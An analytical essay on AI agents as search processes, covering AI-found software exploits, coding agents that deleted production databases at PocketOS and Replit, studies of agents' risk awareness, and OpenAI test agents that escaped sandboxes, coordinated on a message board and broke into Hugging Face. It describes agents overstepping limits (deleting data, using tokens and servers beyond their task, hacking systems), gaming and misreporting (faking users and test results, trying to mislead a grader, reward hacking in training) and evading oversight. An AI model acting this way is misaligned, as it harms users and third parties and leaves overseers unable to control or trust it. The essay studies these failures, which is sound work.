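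A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and turned up a 16-year-old flaw in heavily fuzzed code.

Mythos Preview was also far better than its predecessors at turning flaws into attacks. Carlini and colleagues gave models a set of already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, models made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in software from OSS-Fuzz. Mythos Preview gained full control of a program ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did. In one case, however, Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that separates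 customers' machines in the cloud but could not build a working attack.

By November, OpenAI had automated the whole sequence for the core of Linux. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run that confirmed 948 flaws and wrote a repair for each, at a cost of $1.2 million. The flaws would let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Markovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits in a single run* that the system also built a working attack for every flaw.

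The machines of 2016 needed a special operating system to make the problem manageable. Linux runs much of the internet, so a similar attack on it would work outside the laboratory. Criminals and spies have no reason to copy DARPA's precautions. That same month, Google reported that an AI framework had autonomously turned flaws into working attacks on real targets (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

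### Guided and blind search compared

A fuzzer makes a huge number of tries, each using little compute. AFL needed several hundred million to build its first valid JPEG. Mythos Preview's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost at most $20 each on average, and a million runs at $20 each would cost $20 million. Because a language model is too expensive to run as many times as a fuzzer, its guesses have to be much better.

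| Search | Target | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 37,391 Debian programs | 28 cents per bug, $21 per working attack | 13,875 bugs, 250 working attacks |
| Mythos Preview | OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings |
| OpenAI's system | Core of Linux | $1.2 million | 948 flaws, each with an attack and a repair |

The flaws OpenAI found cost about $1,270 each, thousands of times as much as Mayhem's bugs, but this doesn't mean the older method was more efficient. Most of Mayhem's bugs had no known use to an attacker. Mayhem also examined a whole catalog of programs, many of which had probably never been tested this way, while people had been checking OpenBSD and Linux for decades. Böhme and Falk found that the cost of finding the next flaw depends heavily on how many easy ones are left.

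Guided search also finds different flaws. The one in FFmpeg appears only when a single frame of video contains far more pieces than it would in any real video. As with the web-server flaw, coverage doesn't steer a fuzzer toward such an input. A reader of the code can notice that two parts of the program store the same count in different sizes and check what happens when the count gets too big for the smaller one. Google found in its own analysis that the flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*).

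Fuzzing still finds flaws that the models miss. In Google's comparison on Chrome's JavaScript engine, only 25% of the specific bugs were found by both methods. Groß thought this figure was probably too low and estimated from further experiments that both methods could find about 60% of the flaws. Even at 60%, many flaws could be found by only one method, and he recommends using both.

Guided search depends on repeated tries too. Only one of the thousand OpenBSD runs found the most serious flaw, and that run cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this price makes sense only in hindsight because, as with "any search process", they couldn't know in advance which run would succeed. If each run had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, another thousand runs would have had only a 63% chance of finding it again.

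Different models also find different flaws. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reported that the security company Echo gave three models the same code and instructions. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates and false alarms. The three models had only one of the 121 in common, and 100 came from a single model. With so little overlap, a fourth model would probably have found more.

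### Whether informed guessing is intelligence

Mythos Preview's method was still a form of search, and it relied heavily on tests. A sanitizer can confirm that a program has misused its memory, so a model can be wrong hundreds of times and still produce a list of real flaws. Without a reliable test, someone has to sort through the guesses, as Echo did.

But the guesses have improved, and that is hard to describe as mere search. On the Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often as Opus 4.6 without many more tries. To find the FFmpeg flaw, it had to work out what a program would do with a kind of video that nobody had made. For software, at least, it could often predict the results of its actions, an ability that LeCun finds missing in almost all agents. It may know nothing about the physical world, but breaking into a server doesn't require that knowledge.

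A skeptic can classify this informed guessing as real intelligence or as very good search. If it is real intelligence, then present AI systems have some of it, in a field where it is dangerous, and the premise that they lack it is wrong. If it is only search, then finding and exploiting a flaw in Linux doesn't take real intelligence, so the lack of it doesn't protect anyone. Classifying it as search fits the 2016 contest better, because Mayhem wrote working attacks with no language model and no general knowledge.

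Neither system chose its own aims. People told Mayhem to maximize a score and Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability, and both worked within limits that other people had set. The person making the request doesn't have to be an expert. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and by morning they had a complete, working attack.

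## Coding agents that deleted production data

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent erased the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS had given it a routine job. Nobody there had asked it to delete anything, whereas the Anthropic engineers who got a working attack overnight had asked for one.

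### The PocketOS deletion

The most direct account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. He posted it on X the day after the deletion, while the data was still missing.

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. Its login details did not match the ones the system expected. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, although it could have stopped and asked.

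To delete a volume, a program has to send Railway a token, a long password that authorizes its commands. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also allowed storage to be deleted.

The agent then sent a single request containing the token, a delete command and the volume's ID. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the command without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production data that customers were using, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

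Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

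Railway restored the data on Sunday. Cooper said his team needed only 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups themselves. The deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's website.

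Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that the sign-up steps steered people toward the broadest kind. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. They agree on what the token in this case could do, which command was run, and that it took effect without delay.

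The lack of a delay before deletion mattered more than the agent's speed. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have let him reverse it however fast the agent had acted. Railway has since added one.

### Whether the agent had a further aim

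When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken. The rule it quoted at greatest length forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, but does not mention storage.

The agent's account, which newspapers called a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model writes what fits the conversation so far, and by then the conversation included the deletion and a user demanding to know why it had happened.

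The agent's actions are better evidence. It met an obstacle and chose a way around it, and when that required a password it didn't have, it searched for one and found it. Knight Capital's order router would not have searched for a password. So the agent was somewhat goal-directed, and its goal was to finish the routine job it had been given.

Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent had any further aim. It named one volume in its request, and the backups were lost only because Railway stored them inside that volume. An agent trying to destroy the data would have had to look for other copies.

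In a later account, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, deleted the database, and then looked for the backups and deleted them too. But the command Crane published was addressed to Railway, not AWS, and Railway confirmed it. Smith's article relies mainly on an interview with the head of a company that sells protection for such keys. The mistake matters because the backups were deleted as a side effect of one request, whereas hunting for them would show a much more worrying kind of persistence.

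Crane's evidence is also incomplete because the deletion worked on the first attempt, so nobody saw what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have asked Crane for help, or it might have searched the rest of the files for a token with more permissions. The incident therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have tried ten actions if necessary or just took the first one that seemed to clear the obstacle.

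The deletion is also a poor example of broad search making an agent dangerous. The agent looked through some files and sent one destructive request. Most of the damage came from the agent's access. The token it used had far too much power and was stored in a file it could read, and the service deleted backups along with the original data.

### Replit and a later case

Nine months earlier, an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was testing whether he could build an application by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

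Lemkin had declared a code freeze and written that he wanted no more changes without his explicit permission. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless ran a command called "db:push". Developers normally use a command of that name to make a database's structure match their code, so it may not have looked like a deletion. The agent later explained that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. As with PocketOS, the explanation is weak evidence, but the empty results were probably the obstacle.

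Next the agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version, but he tried anyway and it worked. Many people called the false statement a lie. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, attributed it to the agent's lack of access to the company's internal documentation. An agent that has no information about a recovery feature can easily write that none exists.

The agent had also invented 4,000 users and reported false test results, according to LatestLY. These actions are harder to explain by ignorance. They look like concealment, but they may instead have been an easy way to make an unfinished application appear to work, which would be reward hacking in pursuit of the task Lemkin had set. It is not clear from Lemkin's posts which it was.

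Unlike the PocketOS agent, the Replit agent did not need to find a password, because Replit had let an agent meant for development work change the production database. Its instructions were much clearer, though. Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes, but the command still ran because his instruction was only text in the agent's input and nothing in the system enforced it. Replit's main remedy was to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which protects production data even from an agent that ignores every instruction.

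Other companies may not have made the same fix. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. This time the backups restored only part of the data.

### Knowing that an action is dangerous

After deleting the volume, the PocketOS agent could explain at length why doing so had been reckless. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap between recognizing that an action is risky and avoiding it.

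The researchers used a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools, so an agent can "delete" files without putting real files at risk. Agents worked through 144 tasks there and produced 934 records of their actions. The researchers kept the records that contained a risky action, removed near-duplicates and filtered the rest by hand, which left 328. They built three tests from each record.

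In the knowledge test, the model read a short summary and judged whether the agent's behavior was risky. For instance, a summary might say that a user's disk was nearly full and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important. In the identification test, the model judged the full record, including the user's instructions and every action and result. In the execution test, the researchers cut the record off just before the risky action and had the model continue as the agent. Another language model scored the safety of the model's actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

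The nine models passed at least 98% of the knowledge tests, but averaged 78% on the identification tests and 13% on the execution tests. The researchers then tried two remedies on the execution tests. One added safety guidelines to the agent's instructions. The other had a second copy of the same model review a summary of each proposed action and send risky ones back.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with guidelines | Execution with reviewer |
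|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The reviewer raised the pass rate by an average of 55 percentage points, although it was no more capable than the agent it was checking. So the agents mostly had the knowledge they needed but did not use it. This looks like the mistake of a person who knows never to reply to a phishing e-mail but replies to one on a busy afternoon. It does not fit a system that was too ignorant to recognize danger or one that was steering toward harm.

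The 13% comes from the hardest moments of tasks that people had designed to be hazardous, because every execution test began at a point from which some agent had previously gone on to do something risky. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents complete everyday tasks safely. The near-perfect knowledge scores may also overstate what the models know. All 328 cases were risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. In the identification test, the model can also see what the action led to, which gives it some hindsight.

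The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and today's are far more capable. Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between a model's general ability and the gap between how well it identifies risks and how well it avoids them. This is a reason to doubt that capability alone closes the gap, but a weak one, because they tested only nine models. The deletions of 2026 show that newer models can still make this kind of mistake, but they don't show how often it happens.

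### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If agents mostly fail by lapses like these, the same agent given the same task again should often do something else. An agent with a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement, borrowing a standard way of splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

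Take two clocks. One is always three minutes fast. The other is three minutes fast half the time and three minutes slow the other half. The average squared error is 9 for both. All of the first clock's error is bias, since it is wrong by the same amount every time. The second clock's errors average out to zero, so it has no bias, and its whole error is variance. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

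error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

It is 0 for the clock that is always fast and 1 for the erratic one.

Hägele and colleagues asked models each question at least 30 times and compared the answers. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. For the programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

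The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, so to control for difficulty, the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more inconsistent, though about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than small ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were, if anything, less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

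In the paper, averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance, as statistics predicts. This method can't be applied to an agent that deletes a database, and the paper notes that actions in the world are often irreversible. It concludes that future AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents and are less likely to involve the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* sharply criticizes this conclusion, objecting that the paper measures incoherence as the share of error due to variance, regardless of how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent", but it could still pursue goals against its users' interests. By the same measure, a rock is extremely coherent because it does the same thing every time. The post adds that the paper more or less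 assumes that models don't deceive people about their goals.

A small calculation shows how serious the first objection is for accidents like the one at PocketOS. Suppose an agent deletes the database in a proportion p of its runs of some task. Score a run 1 if it deletes and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the right answer. The average score is p, so bias² is p². The average squared error is p, which leaves p − p² for the variance. The error-incoherence is

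(p − p²) / p = 1 − p.

If the agent deletes the database once in 10,000 runs, its error-incoherence is 99.99%, only because the deletions are so rare. An agent that sabotaged one run in 10,000 on purpose, choosing the runs at random, would get the same score.

The measure is also based only on outcomes, which can vary even when the aim stays the same. A thief who wants one particular painting could steal it, set off an alarm or find the gallery closed, depending on the day. Hägele and colleagues did not test what their models would try next if blocked.

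They acknowledge that their results are also limited to tasks with clear right answers and to models whose training, they believe, had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. Eurisko's rule H59, which assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries every time, would have been an example of nearly pure bias.

The paper still supports the modest claim that much of what goes wrong on long tasks is erratic, and that another run might have gone well. That is some reason to read the PocketOS deletion as a lapse. But lapses are still a problem for anyone running agents on a large scale. At one deletion per million tasks, a service that handles ten million tasks a day would average ten deletions a day, with no aim behind any of them. The breadth here comes from the number of agents at work, even though each one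 tries very little.

### Counting incidents

It would matter a great deal whether the real figure is one in a million or one in a thousand, and several organizations have begun to collect cases. METR has collected 44. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gathered nearly 700 from users' posts, and in September 2026 Axios reported on tens of thousands of episodes. The largest total is hundreds of times the smallest, probably more because of what each collection counts and where its cases come from than because of how agents behave.

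A collection of users' posts includes only cases that somebody noticed, thought worth telling, and described in public. PocketOS and Replit both became known this way. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, and the agent's written apology gave it a vivid detail. A company that quietly restored a backup would not appear in such a collection. Smith's article mentions an agent that someone had asked for a sample database. The agent found a key, logged in to a remote server, and copied real personal data to a place where the whole team could see it. That case never made the news. It comes from a vendor with a product to sell and has no named victim, so it needs to be followed up before it can count as evidence.

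A total in the tens of thousands depends most on how an episode is defined. An agent that works for hours may break the same rule fifty times, which could count as one episode or fifty. A count can also give the loss of PocketOS's database the same weight as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because each is one case.

METR's set is small enough for people to examine each case closely, which makes it useful for learning how agents go wrong. But the right response also depends on how often they go wrong, since 44 cases in 44,000 runs would call for a very different response from 44 in 44 million.

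The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. If agents carry out n tasks, a proportion r of them go wrong, and a proportion s of those end up in the collection, the number of recorded cases is C = n × r × s. The rate is therefore

r = C / (n × s).

The same 700 recorded cases can fit very different failure rates. If they came from 100 million tasks and one failure in 100 was recorded, the failure rate was 7 in 10,000. If they came from 10 billion tasks and one failure in ten was recorded, the rate was 7 in 10 million, which is 1,000 times lower. These task counts and recording rates are invented because public collections do not supply real ones. A rise in recorded cases over time is just as ambiguous, since more people may be using agents, or more of them may be posting about failures.

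Individual records can also contain errors. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which a language model wrote, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered everything. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, compiled from press reports, mentions the recovery. A record of the Replit case based on the agent's first statement would have listed the data as permanently lost, although Lemkin restored it soon afterward.

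Crane's post also lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and watched the agent run more commands, and another from a user who lost a dissertation while looking for duplicate articles. These complaints make it less likely that the PocketOS incident was an isolated case. But Crane was looking for failures, so his list leaves out users whose agents stopped when told to.

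Estimating how often coding agents delete production data would require logs from the companies that run them. Someone would need to sample runs at random, including those where nothing went wrong, and apply one definition of deletion to all of them. If deletions are rare, the sample would have to be large. Finding none in 1,000 random runs would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a deletion.

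## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes hundreds of agents working together for days on something nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, August 26.

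### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack, a step that fuzzers don't perform. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software. The agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw and has to develop it into an attack that runs code without permission. It proves success by submitting a "flag", a piece of secret data from inside the target. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and that any other approach would fail.

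Some of the tasks can't be done the intended way, because not every flaw lets an attacker take control. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators estimate this share at 30 to 40%. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Both figures could be right if models had solved some of that 30 to 40% in ways the creators did not intend.

On July 7 and 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with enough budget to run for days. Each was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters for dangerous requests, because OpenAI wanted to measure the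 models' maximum capabilities.

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. Agents sometimes needed to install software, so the sandboxes could reach a server that stored software packages. Otherwise isolated agents shared this server, which could reach the internet.

### From a note to a message board

The trouble with the package server began in training. On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not reach the files it needed. It tried to get to the internet through the server and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents soon found notes like this and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same password for fetching packages.

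By May 26, agents had found a flaw in the server that let them reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists these among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

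The agents' traffic crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and started a fresh server on July 6, which erased the messages. It resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet again on July 8 and later used another flaw in the server that nobody had known about.

The attack's main message board also dates from July 8. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible because the program it was attacking discarded the output it needed. It had noticed other agents' activity on the server and found that it could leave messages in the names of folders, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

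### The break-in and its discovery

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI was not running that check, but an agent couldn't easily find this out because submitting an answer ended its run. Some agents also tried to mislead the automated grader.

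The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it hosted records of other models' attempts at similar tests, which might contain clues about the scorer. On July 10, an agent found 14 working access tokens, a kind of password, that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset. It posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of the company's production servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

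About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Wijk and colleagues found that, by July 13, the agents still had no general way past the scorer they imagined and had learned little about it from the break-in. This contradicts OpenAI's statement that the group "successfully completed its objectives".

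Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data.

OpenAI discovered its role because its agents were also attacking OpenAI. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in its systems, where agents read 956 stored secrets, Axios reported. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. They compared findings with Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

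The agents were slower than the Slammer worm, which infected most vulnerable machines in ten minutes. More than six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the first theft from Hugging Face, so OpenAI had time to intervene. OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, and says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

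### Evidence for a search

The number of agents alone made it likely that at least one would do something unusual. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever use a package server to ask strangers for help, the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents would do so is about 95%. The 30,000 is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the exact number. The idea was probably more common than one in 10,000, because other agents had set up a smaller board on the same server five hours earlier, and the founder of the main board did not know about it.

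Longer runs also gave agents more chances. OpenAI compared agents at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model can write while working on a problem. Agents at higher levels were more likely to use the message board.

The board then retained the agents' discoveries. An agent that found a password or a flaw posted it, and others started from there. Each discovery stayed available, like the doors that stayed open for the burglar, but here hundreds of agents could use it. One agent found the tokens, others copied its method for reading private data, and another was the first to run commands.

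Individual agents did not need lasting memory for this. When the agent that founded the board was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and much more budget left. The newer agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others. On July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator rights without repeating the original break-in.

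Some of the agents' reasons for joining also sound like broad search. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons in the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of July 11. An agent could have several labels.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
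| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents often had no clear account of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. The agent that first ran commands there, and then coordinated much of the attack, had written that other agents' logs might contain something new even if all those agents had failed. The agents kept any password that gave them access to a new system, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code.

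### Evidence for a goal

However, 97 of the 100 agents were labeled as seeking information about the scorer, so at least 41 of the 44 agents labeled "opportunistic exploration" must also have had that label. The sample therefore doesn't divide neatly into agents with a goal and agents that were just looking around.

Their choice of target fits this. Slammer sent itself to any address its formula produced, but the agents chose Hugging Face because it might have what they needed. The agent that sent out hundreds of assignments had others check whether Hugging Face's network was connected to the machines running the test. When they found no connection, that agent seemed to abandon the attack, but its record ends soon afterward, so it may have run out of budget.

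The agents also changed routes when something blocked them. OpenAI closed the first routes through the package server on July 5 and 6, but agents were online again by July 8. When Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots, they looked for ways around the block. This is persistence, although part of it was persistence by the group rather than by individual agents, as with Ofria's self-copying programs. Most of the agents that got out on July 8 were new runs that had not encountered the earlier block.

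It is less clear what the agents would have done after Hugging Face shut them out. One considered getting a new token but decided to wait, and another mistook the block for an overloaded service. Most of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had already stopped by then.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that stopped a plan to e-mail a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). Across all the records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

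Tang and colleagues had found a similar gap between recognizing a risk and avoiding it, and did not invoke a hidden goal to explain it. But the behavior at Hugging Face was far more consistent than the lapses they measured. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. If we count joining as an error and take the proportion as 90%, the error-incoherence measure from *The Hot Mess of AI* is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so nearly all the error is bias. However, some of this consistency came from copying, because the agents were reading one another's messages, whereas *The Hot Mess of AI* measured separate attempts at the same question.

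Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Some experiments to learn about the test required an agent to end its run or risk crashing it. Agents volunteered for these, sometimes under pressure from others. An agent trying only to pass its own task would have had little reason to agree.

The volunteers often had less to lose than other agents, because coordinators looked for agents that had little budget left or had already seen a correct flag, which the agents thought would disqualify them. One volunteer wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment canceled its own experiment minutes before submitting, because the risk to passing its own task seemed greater than the benefit to the others.

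The agents' willingness to help one another may also have come from training. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to settings without it. Only 21 of the 100 agents that joined were labeled as helping others.

The agents could have done all of this without forming an aim of their own. OpenAI had told them to pass a test, and most of their behavior makes sense as an attempt to get a passing score. But OpenAI had asked them to use one particular flaw, and they pursued the score by other means, so LeCun's remark that the year's agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" does not fit this case.

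### Impossible tasks

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. To compare the two groups, let D be the number of tasks discussed. Then 0.93 × D of them came from the 198 unsolved tasks, and 0.07 × D came from the other 700. The ratio between the two rates is

(0.93 × D / 198) / (0.07 × D / 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. Because 93% is a rounded figure, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51. If D counts each task once, it is at most about 213, so at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks appeared on the board.

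OpenAI regards the impossible tasks as a major cause of the incident. If getting stuck led the agents to turn to the board, that would be good evidence of goal-directedness.

But blocked agents also search for longer. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one with an impossible task can continue until its budget runs out. Suppose every agent, blocked or not, has the same very small chance of finding and using the board in any hour. An agent that runs for 47 hours is then about 47 times as likely to use the board as one that finishes in an hour, even though it never changes how it searches.

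Running time could therefore explain part of the ratio, and conceivably all of it. An hour-by-hour comparison of blocked and unblocked agents would show how much. If both used the board at the same hourly rate, the ratio would reflect only longer searches, but a higher rate among blocked agents would mean that being blocked changed what they tried. OpenAI has not published that comparison, and it withheld the agents' exact budgets.

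The same problem affects the finding about reasoning effort. Doubling the length of a search roughly doubles a small chance of success, without any change in strategy. A steeper rise would suggest that agents turned to riskier methods as the ordinary ones ran out. OpenAI reports that agents often did this, which favors the goal-directed interpretation, but it has not shown how much of the increase in participation this explains.

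A system that stopped when it found its task impossible would have avoided much of this. But an agent can't easily tell an impossible task from one that is merely difficult. If OpenAI had trained the research model to give up easily, the model would also have been worse at difficult tasks.

### Changes during training

OpenAI also looked for earlier signs of this behavior by searching the reasoning that agents had written during training. Over part of one training run that contributed to the research model, the agents increasingly probed and exploited parts of their environment outside their tasks. This was particularly common when expected tools were missing or broken.

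In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a local copy of a social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, and used them to change the time. The task's scoring system rewarded the result, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original through a flaw in the setup, copied it, and earned a reward.

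The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Wiping the package server in July erased the messages, but the research model retained what it had learned when OpenAI trained it while the earlier boards were active. OpenAI thinks this training made the idea of starting another board more obvious.

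Training is a search with retention, in which the reward determines what is retained. Sims's simulated creatures fell over because falling scored well, and a model can likewise learn to probe the security restrictions around it if probing scores well. On this account, the agents could have probed out of habit, without representing the scorer as something to defeat. But they constantly mention the scorer in their written reasoning, which is evidence against such a simple account. The reward may have reinforced both the habit and an interest in whatever awards the points.

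The model was also becoming more capable as probing rose, so the rise alone doesn't show how much the rewards contributed. An agent with better technical skills can find more openings even if it is no more inclined to look for them. To measure the effect of the rewards, OpenAI would need to train a similar model without rewarding out-of-bounds success and compare the two. Its method could also have missed probing that the agents did not mention in their reasoning.

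### The effect of the production setup

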